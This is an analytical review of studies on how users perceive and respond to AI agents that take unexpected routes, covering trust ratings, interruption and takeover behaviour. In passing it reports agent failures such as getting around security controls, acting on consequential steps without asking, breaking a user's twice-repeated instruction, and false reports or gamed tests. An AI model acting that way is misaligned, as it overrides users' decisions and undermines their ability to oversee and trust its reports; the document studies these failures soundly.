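The failures people rated as most serious were generally those they thought hardest to notice, such as getting around security controls or taking a consequential step without asking. Across the 23 categories, the correlation between average severity and average noticeability was −0.61. Mittal and colleagues connect this to an older argument about automation, that the danger comes less from how much a system does than from how little of it people can see. On that view, a user should mind an unexpected method less if she can watch the agent use it, as when it opens an unfamiliar travel site in front of her.

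The correlation may overstate the connection between noticeability and severity, because each average mixes ratings from people who had experienced the failure with ratings from people who were imagining it. Those with experience generally rated failures as less serious and easier to notice. Only 1 of 14 raters had experienced an exposure of private information, which would raise that category's average severity rating and lower its average noticeability rating. In categories that most raters had experienced, the mix would have the opposite effect. This could produce some negative correlation even if noticeability had no effect on how serious a failure seemed.

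### Does living through a failure make it seem milder?

The 73 participants gave 365 sets of ratings. In 187 of them, the participant had experienced the failure being rated. In 114, they had not but could imagine it, and in 64, they did not think it would happen in their work. Participants who had experienced a failure rated its severity 0.60 points lower than those who could imagine it, and 0.84 points lower than those who thought it implausible. They also rated their willingness to delegate again higher than these two groups did, by 0.87 and 0.98 points respectively.

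The statistical model allowed for differences between people and between categories, so the result does not simply reflect common failures being mild. Mittal and colleagues compare the result to a known pattern in risky choices, in which people give more weight to a risk they have read about than to one they have learned about through experience.

There is good reason to doubt that experience itself made people more relaxed. The study recruited frequent users, so its July sample would have missed anyone who had lost a database in the spring and given up on agents. Such people exist, but it isn't clear how many. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) mentions, only as anecdote, people who tried coding with agents with poor results. Including them would probably lower the experienced group's willingness to delegate, perhaps by a lot.

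The two groups also answered different questions. People who had experienced a failure rated their most recent one, while the others had just read a vivid scenario and rated how serious a failure would be if it happened to them. Someone whose agent had skipped a test would rate that, while someone with no such experience might picture the empty database, and this could explain the entire difference in severity. Memory could also matter, since people who have gone on using agents happily may not recall how reluctant they were right after the failure.

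The finding about noticeability is also limited because people can report only the failures they noticed. If an agent broke a rule and the user never found out, she would answer that she had not experienced this, and her case would not count among the failures that were hard to notice.

People can still be worried about an agent's behavior just after experiencing it. Pochampally and colleagues had 20 students, all new to agents of this kind, use one to write and send an email to a professor, which it sent without showing a preview. Most of the students thought the email was adequate or good, but all 20 named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the task. The study had no comparison group that only imagined the event, so it can't show whether experience raised or lowered their concern. To find out, researchers would have to question the same people before and after a failure and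 keep following those who quit. Experiments that measure users' confidence as an agent works come closer to this than a survey can.

### What users changed afterwards

Users can rate a failure as minor even when it made a lot of work for them. After an agent overstepped its limits, one participant in Mittal and colleagues' study inspected the changes, discarded them all and redid the fix by hand, but rated the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again. Another left an over-engineered change unused and had to steer the agent back to discussing the design, but rated the failure not at all serious. In the coding sessions analysed in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, 90.5% of misalignments took extra effort from the developer or reduced their trust, but did not damage the system. If people judge seriousness by lasting damage, their ratings will leave out most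 of the trouble an agent's unexpected approach causes them.

Participants also described longer-term changes in how they work with agents. The most common, making up 36% of the changes, was to revise their instructions. After failures of authority, people tended to restrict what the agent could do without asking. After false reports or gamed tests, they started checking the agent's work themselves. The participant who redid the fix now spells out the limits of each task and reviews the changes before accepting them, instead of trusting the agent's summary. The participant who received the over-engineered change now tells the agent not to write code until they agree on the scope, and limits its time and number of attempts.

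People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to propose new permissions, while those who had experienced it tended to propose better instructions and more checking. Mittal and colleagues think experienced users rate failures as less serious partly because they already have remedies they have used. That is plausible, but the study did not measure whether the remedies worked. More instructions seem unlikely to help much when an agent has just ignored a clear one. They make more sense when the user never said how they expected the task to be done.

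### Where research attention has gone

Mittal and colleagues also asked whether researchers study the failures that users encounter. For each category, AI agents searched for signs of an organised research community, such as a heavily cited paper, a benchmark that others reuse or a regular workshop. The agents found 214 such items, but only 20 dealt with an agent acting for a user whose expectations mattered. The researchers then graded how mature the research on each category was in that setting, and three of the 23 categories received the top grade.

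Research was, if anything, less mature for the failures that more people had experienced (a correlation of −0.46). Eleven of 17 raters had seen an agent keep running without making progress, but the search found only three papers on preventing this, none about agents working for a user. Only one of 14 raters had experienced exposure of private information, yet there are benchmarks, a workshop and a conference track on it. Mittal and colleagues do not object to this attention, because even a rare leak can do grave harm. The search will have missed some work, and when one of the researchers checked 98 of the items, 15 fitted their category only partly or not at all.

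The three categories closest to the route have counterparts in older fields. Aviation researchers use "plan continuation error" for crews who persist with a plan after conditions have changed, and robotics researchers study "explicable planning", which aims for plans that make sense to the people watching. Execution deviation corresponds to "conformance checking" in process mining, where researchers compare records of how an organisation carried out its work with the prescribed procedure. Conformance checking could detect when an agent abandons an approved plan, but not when it departs from a preference the user never stated.

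## How does an unexpected route change a user's confidence in the agent?

When the travel agency's page appeared, the traveller had no ticket to check, so she could judge the agent only by what it had done so far. She lost some confidence in it anyway.

### What a user can judge before there is a result

In a review of why people rely on machines too much or too little, Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, sort the information behind a person's trust into three kinds:

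- *Performance* is what the automation does and has done, including how reliable, predictable and able it is.
- *Process* is how it works, and whether that way of working suits the situation and the person's goals.
- *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as the designers intended.

A new user has no record of the agent's performance. She probably learns little about its purpose while it works, though she might wonder whether its maker earns a commission from the agency. Until there is a result, the process on her screen is most of what she can judge. According to Lee and See, people also use one kind of information to infer another, so someone who sees how a system works will estimate how well it will perform.

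An unexpected route can damage trust in two of these ways at once, because the user doubts the agent's method and also finds the agent less predictable, which counts as performance. Lee and See add that trust based on one kind of information is fragile, while trust based on several can be quite stable. If so, a traveller whose agent has booked five good trips should be less shaken when it uses an odd seller than someone using the agent for the first time.

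A loss of confidence is sometimes justified. Lee and See call trust "calibrated" when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust leads people to misuse a system, and too little leads them to stop using a good one. The shop owner whose agent reads old payment records, for example, may lose confidence just before the agent finds the double charges.

### Surprise in the cockpit

Automation surprises in aviation involve autoflight systems, which steer an airliner according to settings the crew enter. *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) includes cases where the system surprises the crew by failing to act. Pilots' typical questions included "What is it doing now?" and "Why did it do this?"

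*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes how cockpit automation surprises pilots. A pilot enters a wrong setting, or the system changes mode on its own, and the crew's idea of what the system will do is wrong. They usually notice when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have started to descend, or climbs through the altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays. By then they may have little time to recover.

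Surprises are most likely when three things coincide:

- the system acts without an instruction immediately beforehand;
- the user has gaps in her understanding of how it behaves in different situations;
- the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

Delegating to an AI agent meets the first condition by design, because one instruction leads to many actions. The traveller also met the second condition, because she didn't know that her agent sorts by fare. But she was watching the screen, so she caught the problem before the agent paid. If she had left it running in another tab, she might have found out from the agency's confirmation email.

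Woods and Sarter studied breakdowns in coordination between crews and automation, but they do not report how much trust the crews lost. Most of these breakdowns had no serious consequences, and designers often replied that the system had performed as designed. But even a harmless surprise shows the user that she was wrong about how the system behaves, so the traveller now has to wonder what else her agent does that she doesn't know about.

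### A warning about the result, or a cost in itself

The agency's page might lower the traveller's confidence for two reasons. She might take it as a sign of a bad result, because a seller she has never heard of might not issue a valid ticket. Or she might mind the route even if the result is good, because she has to spend ten minutes reading reviews of the agency, she did not get to choose who receives her personal details, and the agent has made a purchase in her name.

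A valid ticket should reassure her if she was worried about the result, but she has still lost the ten minutes and the agency still has her details on record. Researchers could therefore test whether an unexpected route lowers confidence even when the result is good and users know it is.

This test can't fully separate the two reasons. A good ticket shows only that this booking worked, and the traveller may still think that an agent that buys from unknown sellers will eventually pick a bad one. If her confidence stays low after a good result, she may be objecting to what she lost by the agent's route or worrying about the next result.

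### Silent choices in Apple's study

In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) at Apple watched people react while an agent was working. They told 20 participants that they had built a simple browser agent, but a researcher in another room was secretly controlling the mouse and keyboard (the *Wizard-of-Oz* method). Participants gave commands in a chat window, watched the work on screen while thinking aloud, and could press a button to interrupt.

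Ten participants looked for holiday homes on Airbnb and ten shopped online. Each had six tasks, only one of which the researchers designed simply to go right:

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Completed correctly | Find a home in San Diego for two adults and a dog. |
| Ambiguous request | Find places for a trip to Springfield, when there are several Springfields. |
| Stuck in a loop | Look only for waterfront homes under $500 a night, an option the agent cannot find. |
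| Completed wrongly | Choose a home for 1 to 5 September. The agent works normally but selects the wrong dates. |
| Risk to money | Pay for the reservation. |
| Social risk | Contact another person on the user's behalf. |

The ambiguous request comes closest to the traveller's case, because the user leaves a choice open and the agent may make it without saying so. Participants' reactions depended on how much the choice mattered. One objected when the agent assumed which of two completely different products they wanted, but did not mind when the alternatives led to much the same result. Another compared the agent to a personal assistant, who would know which city they meant. A third worried about landing on one product's page without learning that another product existed. That complaint is mainly about the route, because the page might have been the right one, but the participant would not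 have known there was a choice.

Cheng and colleagues found that people forgave errors more readily when they were exploring than when they had a specific goal. At the other extreme, a participant who wanted to automate a repeated job expected the agent to do exactly the right steps in the right order. That user's request includes the route, so any departure from it is an error.

Yet some participants said they especially did not want the agent to choose for them when they were exploring. The two findings are compatible if a person who is browsing can recover from a wrong turn in a click or two, but misses options she hoped to see when the agent chooses without telling her. The traveller wasn't exploring but wanted one ticket for one conference, so if this explanation is right, she would be less forgiving.

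Participants were also comfortable handing over work on websites they knew well, but they wanted to see the intermediate steps on unfamiliar ones, even when little was at stake. One gave the example of registering a bus card for the first time. Someone who has never done this can't tell a strange step from a required one, so the process is less useful to her as evidence, and she probably has more reason to want an explanation.

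Some participants did use the route to judge the result. One said that watching the agent scroll through a list would reveal that it had looked at only six rentals. The final answer alone might not show this, and a recommendation based on six homes is less useful than one based on sixty. But another participant pointed out that delegating would not save much time or energy if the user followed the agent in full detail.

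None of the listed tasks had the agent change an agreed plan, so the comments on replanning describe what people thought they would want. One person wanted to be told about changes as they happened, particularly if the agent was making a purchase, because the user has "already agreed on a plan" that the agent is no longer following. Another would have accepted a note at the end saying what had changed.

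These are useful descriptions of why people object, but they don't measure how much confidence anyone lost. Cheng and colleagues sorted 612 quotes by theme and did not ask for ratings of trust. All 20 participants worked for the same company as the researchers and had some prior exposure to agents, and 14 were engineers. The researchers acknowledge that employees may have given answers they thought would be welcome.

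### The email that went out without a preview

Pochampally and colleagues did collect ratings, from 20 computer science undergraduates who used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, change files and send messages. Each student gave it four tasks besides the email to a professor. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven questions, including how successful it was, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. The table shows the averages for those three.

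| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a final assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Participants trusted the agent significantly less on the email task than on any other task except the schedule, and their wish to be asked was significantly stronger than on any of the other four tasks. The task was to write *and send* an email, so participants expected the agent to send it, but it gave them no chance to read the draft first. One student acknowledged having told the agent to send it, but still thought it should have waited because they might have wanted to add or remove something.

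Pochampally and colleagues classify the students' reaction as delegation regret rather than automation surprise because, unlike a surprised pilot, the students understood what the agent had done and objected only to its acting without permission. If that description is right, the students objected to the route itself. An email to a professor goes out under the student's name, and the student can't take it back.

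The ratings support this less clearly than the comments do. The email task also had the lowest average success rating, 0.60 to 1.10 points below the other tasks, while its trust rating was 0.70 to 0.85 points below. Some of the lost trust may therefore reflect a weaker email. But some students may have rated success lower because the agent sent the email without asking. Pochampally and colleagues do not compare trust between students who rated the task a success and those who did not.

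A weak email doesn't seem to explain the jump in how much students wanted the agent to ask first. The schedule had the second-lowest success rating, and students still didn't much want the agent to ask before making it.

The schedule task is in some ways a better example of an unexpected step with a good result. The agent gave students a schedule and also saved it as a file without telling them. Eight of the 20 said this surprised them, and one complained that the agent "failed to mention" the extra file. Average success was 4.30, and average trust was about the same as in the other tasks, except the email task. So people can notice and dislike an unannounced step without much visible effect on average trust. However, the average could hide a drop in trust among those eight, and an extra file is much easier to deal with than a sent email.

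High stakes alone did not reduce trust either. A mistake in checking the final assignment could have lowered a student's grade, but the agent only said which file to submit and let the student submit it. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that students reacted to the email because it was irreversible and someone else would see it. They acknowledge that the two tasks differ in too many ways to be sure.

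Every student also did the tasks in the same order, with the email second, so it is hard to separate the effect of the email from the shock of seeing an agent act for the first time. The low rating did not carry over to the next task, where average trust was 3.95. Lee and See say trust has high "functional specificity" when it differs between the functions of one system. For example, a student may stop trusting an agent to send email and still trust it to compare internships.

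### Correct work, but at the wrong depth

Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, kept the quality of the work the same and changed how far the agent went without approval. A proactive agent does useful work before anyone asks for it, so its user has to decide how much initiative to allow. They call this *intervention depth* and divide it into three levels:

- *prepare*, where the agent gathers or organises material but does not present it or change anything;
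- *suggest*, where it presents its work for the user to review;
- *execute*, where it acts without further confirmation.

Intervention depth is only one part of a route. The traveller's agent could ask for approval before every payment and still buy from the unknown agency, or it could go to the airline's site, as she expected, and pay without asking. Results about intervention depth therefore apply to whether the agent asks before paying, but not directly to which seller it chooses.

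The 30 participants were students and professionals familiar with language models, and 26 had used agents before. Each read four logs of an agent's work over a simulated week and imagined being its user. In one log, a person taking a language class tells the agent on day 1 to get confirmation before adding any review session or reminder. On day 2 the agent proposes a 15-minute session, waits for approval and adds it. The user repeats the rule on day 3. On day 4 the agent adds another session and a reminder without asking, then tells the user. The new session fits the calendar and covers the right material.

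Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after days 2, 4 and 7. The table shows how the average changed from one rating to the next, depending on whether the agent had gone as far as the user wanted.

| Earlier behavior | Later behavior | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right depth | Right depth | +0.17 |
| Right depth | Wrong depth | −1.86 |
| Wrong depth | Right depth | +1.27 |
| Wrong depth | Wrong depth | −0.44 |

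A fall of 1.86 on a five-point scale is large, given that the work was correct throughout. One participant said there had been no major harm in the end but trusted the agent less because it had not done what the user requested. The wrong depth could also mean doing too little. In another log, the agent kept asking after the user had told it to go ahead on its own, and one participant "stopped trusting it after it asked the user again twice".

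Returning to the right depth did not fully restore trust. When the agent went from the right depth to the wrong one and back, average trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated the last action as highly appropriate (4.71). One participant explained that "there is no guarantee it will not repeat the earlier behavior".

Oh and colleagues conclude that trust can be easier to lose than to rebuild. That may be true, but readers had good reason to stay cautious. They had seen the agent break the rule once in three attempts, and complying once more is weak evidence that it won't break the rule again. Trust ratings that start near the top of a scale also have more room to fall than to rise.

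In a separate set of comparisons, participants chose between two agents for an imagined user. When the content was equally good, they picked the agent with the right depth for that user 88.3% of the time. Their own tastes don't fully explain this, since they picked it in 85.7% of cases when the user's preference matched theirs and in 90.6% when it didn't.

Participants also chose between an agent with the right depth whose work had a gap or mistake and one with the wrong depth whose work was complete. Their choices depended on what the user had asked for:

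- When the user required approval, 68.3% chose the agent that asked first, despite its incomplete work.
- When the user had told the agent to go ahead, only 15.0% chose the one that did so. The rest preferred complete work from an agent that asked unnecessarily.

People tolerate too little initiative from an agent much more readily than too much. This fits the idea that users mind the route itself, apart from the result, since an unapproved action takes a decision away from them and an unnecessary question only delays them by a few seconds. But worry about the result could also explain it. If the agent asks first, the user can spot a missing detail before anything changes. If it acts without asking, any mistake is already in the calendar.

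Another part of the study gives clearer evidence that people will turn down a good result if getting it interferes with their current work. In one scenario, an agent offers to write up a user's work history for a later job application, but doing it now would use up AI credits that the user needs for an application due that day. Across three scenarios of this kind, participants accepted correct help that competed with their current work only 26.7% of the time. They accepted help prepared overnight 97.8% of the time, even though it needed correcting in the morning. These answers measure willingness to accept help, not confidence in the agent.

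The fall of 1.86 points may be larger than it would be in ordinary use. The participants were reading about someone else's calendar, and in Mittal and colleagues' survey people who only imagined a failure rated it as more serious than those who had experienced it. The questionnaire also asked each time whether the agent had checked with the user first, which would have drawn attention to the behavior the researchers were varying. Most importantly, the agent in the study broke an explicit instruction the user had given twice. The traveller had never told her agent where to buy the ticket, so she might be more forgiving.

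Automated tests may miss this kind of loss of trust. Oh and colleagues also had language models judge how much a user would trust agents working in a simulated environment. The judges' ratings mostly followed the quality of the work (correlation 0.70). They gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 4.60 out of 5 for perceived technical competence and 4.72 for how understandable it was, although it chose the user's preferred depth only 52.4% of the time. The judges and the human participants assessed different runs, so the study can't show how much their ratings would differ on the same run.

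### Which study separates the route from the result?

Only Oh and colleagues changed how the agent acted while keeping the result the same, so their study is the best evidence that the route alone can lower confidence. In Cheng and colleagues' task with the wrong dates, an ordinary-looking route led to a bad result. The tasks in Pochampally and colleagues' study differed in both what the agent did and how well it did it.

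Even with the result fixed, we can't tell how much of the lost trust came from worry about future results and how much from dislike of the conduct itself. Oh and colleagues told participants to consider several things, including the agent's accuracy, its consistency and their confidence in it in new situations, but collected only one overall rating. Separate ratings might have shown that trust in the agent's accuracy held steady while confidence in new situations fell. The participants' comments suggest that they felt both worry and dislike.

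None of the three studies collected ratings when the user first saw an unexpected route and didn't yet know the result. Cheng and colleagues recorded remarks during the work but no ratings, and the other two studies collected ratings after the agent had finished. This gap is significant because the traveller has to decide whether to press pause before knowing the result.

An experiment could fill this gap by having agents reach the same results by expected and unexpected routes, on tasks that matter to the participants. Participants would rate their confidence in the agent when they see the route and again after they see the result. If the traveller's confidence drops when the agency's page opens but recovers once the airline confirms her seat, she was mostly worried about the ticket. If her confidence stays low, the researchers could ask whether she expects the agent's next ticket to be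 valid and whether she would let the agent choose the seller again.

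## When do users interrupt an agent, and when do they keep control?

The traveller paused her agent because she had lost confidence in it. She took over the browser to keep her password private and gave it back a minute later. Researchers have long studied confidence as one of the main reasons people take control.

### Confidence in the agent and in oneself

Lee and Moray (1994), in *Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation*, had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant. They could work its controls by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. In general, people used the automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and worked by hand when the opposite was true. As a rule:

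take control if S > T

S is the user's confidence that she would do the task acceptably herself, and T is her confidence that the agent would. By this rule, a user who distrusts her agent will still leave it alone if she trusts herself even less with the task, while a user who trusts her agent fairly well will take over a task she is sure she can do herself.

The rule leaves out the costs of each choice. If the traveller takes over, she has to work out where the agent has got to and then finish the booking. If she doesn't, she has to sit and watch. Suppose she could put a price on each of these:

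- V, the cost of a bad booking, is $100.
- E, the effort of doing the remaining steps herself, is $10.
- W, the cost of watching the agent do them, is $4.
- K, the cost of switching control in either direction, is $5.

She should take over if the improvement she expects in the result is worth more than the extra effort and the switch:

(S − T) × V > E − W + K

With these prices, the right-hand side is $11. If S is 0.95 and T starts at 0.90, taking over would gain her only $5, so she lets the agent work. When the agency's page appears, T falls to 0.80 and the gain rises to $15, so she takes over.

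Once she has control, the cost of switching counts in favour of keeping it:

(S − T) × V > E − W − K

Now the right-hand side is only $1. Even if her confidence in the agent recovers fully to 0.90, the level at which she earlier left it alone, the $5 gain is enough for her to keep control. Near the end of a task, E and W are both close to zero, and the right-hand side falls to about −$5. She will then make the last click herself even if the agent would be slightly more reliable.

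These prices are invented, and people don't do this calculation when they book a flight. The rule also treats control only as a means to a good result, whereas participants in Oh and colleagues' study seemed to care about who made the decision too. Still, the rule shows why we can't predict who will finish the task from the user's confidence alone.

### Measuring who has control

To study when people take control of an agent, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues recorded 20 people doing 20 web tasks each with one (*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, 2026). The resulting dataset of 400 tasks is called CowCorpus. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a return flight from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and each person chose the other ten. The agent, a browser extension running on GPT-4o, highlighted each action before carrying it out. The person could let it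 proceed, pause it or take over at any point.

Guo and colleagues define an intervention as an unbroken run of steps by the person, so only a takeover counts. Someone who pauses the agent, looks at the page and lets it continue has not intervened. Here is an invented example of one user who intervenes five times across four tasks.

| Task | What the user does | What happens next | Handed back? |
|---|---|---|---|
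| Hotel search, 8 steps | Closes a pop-up at step 3 | The agent does steps 4 to 8 | Yes |
| Flight booking, 12 steps | Signs in at steps 4 to 6 | The agent does steps 7 to 11 | Yes |
| The same flight booking | Clicks "Buy" at step 12 | The task ends | No |
| Restaurant booking, 11 steps | Takes over at step 5 and finishes alone | The task ends | No |
| Shoe shopping, 10 steps | Corrects the size filter at step 6 | The agent does steps 7 to 10 | Yes |

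Guo and colleagues calculate four measures for each user:

- *Intervention frequency* is the number of interventions divided by the number of steps by anyone. This user has 5 in 41 steps, or 12%.
- *Intervention intensity* is the user's steps divided by the agent's steps. Here it is 13 ÷ 28, or 46%.
- *Intervention position* is how far through the task the user's steps fall on average, where 1 is the last step. Here it is 0.64, mainly because of the seven steps at the end of the restaurant booking.
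- *Handback rate* is the share of interventions after which the agent takes at least one more step. Here it is 3 out of 5, or 60%.

The handback rate doesn't distinguish the flight purchase from the restaurant booking. In the restaurant task, the user gave up on the agent and did most of the work herself. In the flight task, the agent did eight of the twelve steps. The user signed in, left it to work, and stepped in again only for the final click, but that click still counts as keeping control under the formula. A low handback rate can therefore mean that a user has lost confidence in the agent or that she prefers to confirm purchases herself.

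The size of the dataset is also uncertain. Guo and colleagues report 2,748 steps by the agent and 1,476 by people. But they also report that people averaged 1.6 steps in a standard task and 0.9 in one of their own. With 200 tasks of each kind, that comes to 500 human steps, about a third of the 1,476 reported. The same calculation for the agent gives 2,640 steps, close to the reported figure. Their intensity figure of 16% to 22% also fits 500 human steps much better than 1,476. It seems safer to assume that people took over for roughly one step in six.

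Participants still spent a lot of time watching the agent. In the standard tasks, the agent's steps took 93.1 seconds on average and the person's took 23.9. When participants were asked whether they had finished faster than they would have without the agent, their average answer was 4.05 out of 7, almost exactly neutral.

### Why people stepped in

Guo and colleagues found three motives in what participants wrote after the tasks:

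- *Error correction.* The agent clicked the wrong thing, acted too early or got stuck in a loop. In one case it chose a location filter before it had finished searching for the product.
- *Preference misalignment.* The agent ignored a stated requirement, such as shoes under $100, or made a choice the user had left open. Some participants realised that they cared about the brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent choosing one.
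- *Assistance.* The user helped with something the agent handled badly, such as a captcha or a drop-down menu. Guo and colleagues also include pre-emptive takeovers here, where the user stopped the agent before it could make a mistake, often on a task that had already gone wrong once.

The traveller's objection to the unknown agency is a case of preference misalignment, and her sign-in is closest to assistance. Presumably people hand control back after solving a captcha and keep it after a pre-emptive takeover. Guo and colleagues' results can't confirm this, because they don't report how common each motive was or how often users handed control back for each one.

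### Four styles from twenty people

Users differed in how they shared control. Guo and colleagues used a standard method, k-means clustering, to sort the 20 participants into four groups with similar scores on the four measures:

| Style | How often the user takes over | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Rarely, and usually late | The user tends to finish the task |
| Hands-on | Often, for many steps, and fairly late | Control goes back and forth |
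| Hands-off | Almost never | The agent does nearly everything |
| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier | The user consistently hands control back |

These descriptions are useful, but they are based on only 20 people in four groups, an average of five per group. K-means also produces as many groups as the researcher specifies, whether or not people fall into that many types. A user who never intervenes has no handback rate, since the formula would divide zero by zero.

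The takeover group's late interventions and low handback rate may partly measure the same thing, because users who take over later have fewer steps to hand back, and those who take over at the last step have none. Both findings also fit the cost rule, since explaining the rest of a task to an agent makes little sense when only two clicks remain. These users might readily hand control back if something went wrong earlier in the task.

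Participants could attempt each task up to three times and chose which attempt to submit. If they tended to submit the smoothest one, the dataset understates how often people take over and how often they keep control.

### Predicting when the user will step in

If an agent could predict when its user was about to take over, it could stop and ask first. Guo and colleagues trained two language models to make this prediction from the steps so far, the current page and the agent's next proposed action. They left out the hands-off group, which never intervened, and tested the models on 251 steps. Users had intervened at 37 of them.

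The abstract reports accuracy gains of 61.4–63.4%, meaning percentage points, over models that were very inaccurate before training. The better of the two trained models, Gemma 27B, went from 23.9% to 85.3%. Before training, it predicted an intervention at nearly every step. Always predicting *no* intervention would also have scored 85.3%, because users left the agent alone at most steps.

Accuracy isn't the best test for an event this rare. The precision and recall that Guo and colleagues report imply that trained Gemma predicted 16 interventions, of which 8 were correct, and missed 29 that did happen. It scored 0.303 out of 1 for good timing, slightly better than the 0.293 for Claude Sonnet 4, which had no training on these data.

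They then built the prediction model into the agent, which now asked the user to step in only when the model predicted an intervention. The researchers invited the original 20 participants to try it, but only four returned, so they recruited 12 new people. Averaged across six questions on effort, control, speed and fit with their preferences, these 16 participants rated the new version 36.8% higher than the first group had rated the old one. The rating for saving time rose from 4.05 to 5.25.

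Guo and colleagues attribute the gain entirely to modelling when people intervene, since they changed nothing else in the agent. But 12 of the 16 users had never used the old version, so the comparison is mostly between different people. The new version also asked less often, and users may have liked that regardless of when it asked. The model missed many interventions in testing, so fewer questions seem at least as likely as better timing to explain the gain. Testing a version that asked just as rarely, but at random moments, would have separated these explanations.

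### Choosing a level of control on every turn

In most agent products, the agent keeps working unless the user intervenes, so it's hard to tell a user who wants the agent in charge from one who hasn't thought about it. Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, avoided this problem by making people choose a role on every turn. Eight members of a chess club each played a full game with an AI teammate. The player could be the "brain", who names a type of piece and lets the AI move it, or the "hand", who moves a piece of the type the AI has named.

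The researchers left out turns where the choice hardly mattered, and players switched roles in 133 of the remaining 381 choices. They switched slightly more in positions where one move could decide the game. In interviews, they said they let the AI choose the piece when they had too many options or didn't know what to do, and chose it themselves when they needed to protect something valuable. Two players kept more control after the AI had made decisions they disliked. This roughly fits Lee and Moray's rule, as players delegated when their self-confidence (S) fell and took control when their trust in the AI (T) fell.

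Choosing a role also took effort, because a player had to think about the position and then about how each role might turn out. Nargund and colleagues suggest that this effort made people stay in the role they already had, much as the cost K does for the traveller.

Surprise had no clear effect. Software that reads facial expressions rated players as a little more surprised before a switch, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The software measured surprise after the *opponent's* move, so it could not show how people react to an unexpected move by their own AI. In interviews, some players took an odd move by the AI as a sign that it had seen something they had missed, while others were frustrated that it had spoiled their plan. An unexpected route can therefore raise or lower T, depending on how the user interprets it.

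With eight players, these results are only suggestive, and the statistical tests treated choices by the same person as if they were independent. Before playing, all eight players said which role they would prefer with teammates of different strengths, but only three then behaved as they had said, which is a reason to be wary of surveys about control.

### Differences between people

In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) studied people who could do each task by hand or give it to an assistant. They had 73 undergraduates do 16 small tasks, such as creating a post or deleting a user, on a website for managing posts and users. One group had only the website, one also had an AI assistant in a chat window, and one had the assistant and was told to use it as much as possible.

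Differences between individuals accounted for about half of the variation in how much people used the assistant (intraclass correlation of 0.50, where 1 would mean each person behaved the same way on every task). The kind of operation made no significant difference. For instance, people did not avoid delegating deletions, although a deletion is harder to undo than a search. Dizon and colleagues conclude that delegation depends more on who the user is than on what the task demands.

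That supports the idea behind the four styles, but I would not conclude that risk is unimportant. The website existed only for the experiment, so participants lost nothing if they let the assistant delete the wrong user. In Pochampally and colleagues' study, where an email went to a professor, students strongly wanted the agent to ask first. If the analysis combined both groups that had the assistant, some of the variation between people may also have arisen because half of them were told to use it.

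The assistant reduced clicks, scrolling and page changes, but people did not finish significantly faster. The time they saved on clicking may have gone into writing requests, waiting for answers and checking the results.

### When the agent asks the user to take over

Sometimes an agent asks the user to take over, and the user may not understand that this is meant to be temporary. In Shome and colleagues' study, Operator repeatedly asked people making slides to press "Take Over" and sign in to Google Slides. One participant thought Operator was asking them to make the slides themselves and said, "you're throwing the job back at me." Operator only needed a password and would then have continued, but a user who reads the request this way has no reason to hand control back.

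Others wanted to interrupt but weren't sure how. One asked for a pause button "if it's going off the rails", which participants in Cheng and colleagues' study had. Manus accepts new messages while working, but some people hesitated to send one in case it derailed the agent or lost its progress. When the first result was poor, several thought it would be quicker to start again than to ask for changes. One had watched the agent take longer to remove a block of text than to create seven slides.

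People also have to notice a problem before they can step in. Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many users did not realise anything had failed. A user who doesn't interrupt may therefore be satisfied, may not know how to intervene, or may think the agent is still working.

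### Why experienced users interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, interrupted it more as they got used to it, which suggests that lack of confidence isn't the main reason people interrupt. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can turn on full automatic approval.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
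|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | Around 9% |

A turn here is the work an agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping. Experienced users intervene at nearly twice the rate of less experienced users, though the difference is only four percentage points. The news site The Decoder summed up the result as experienced users not intervening much more often.

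Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. A new user approves actions one at a time, so she can refuse a bad one before it happens and rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. If the traveller's agent asked before opening each website, she would refuse the agency's site at the prompt, which would not count as an interruption. If she trusted the agent enough to turn those prompts off, she would have to press pause to make the same objection, so her interruption rate would rise even though she trusted the agent more.

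The change in approval settings probably can't explain the whole rise in interruptions. If experience changed only the share of users with automatic approval on, from 20% to 40%, they would have to interrupt 21% of turns with it on and 1% with it off for the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9%, and a gap that wide seems unlikely. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also have better instincts about when to step in, or may take on harder tasks that need more input.

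The experienced users are an unusual group too. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who lost confidence early and stopped using Claude Code would not have reached that number. The figures therefore compare newer users with those who stayed, and may be weak evidence of how any one person's confidence changed.

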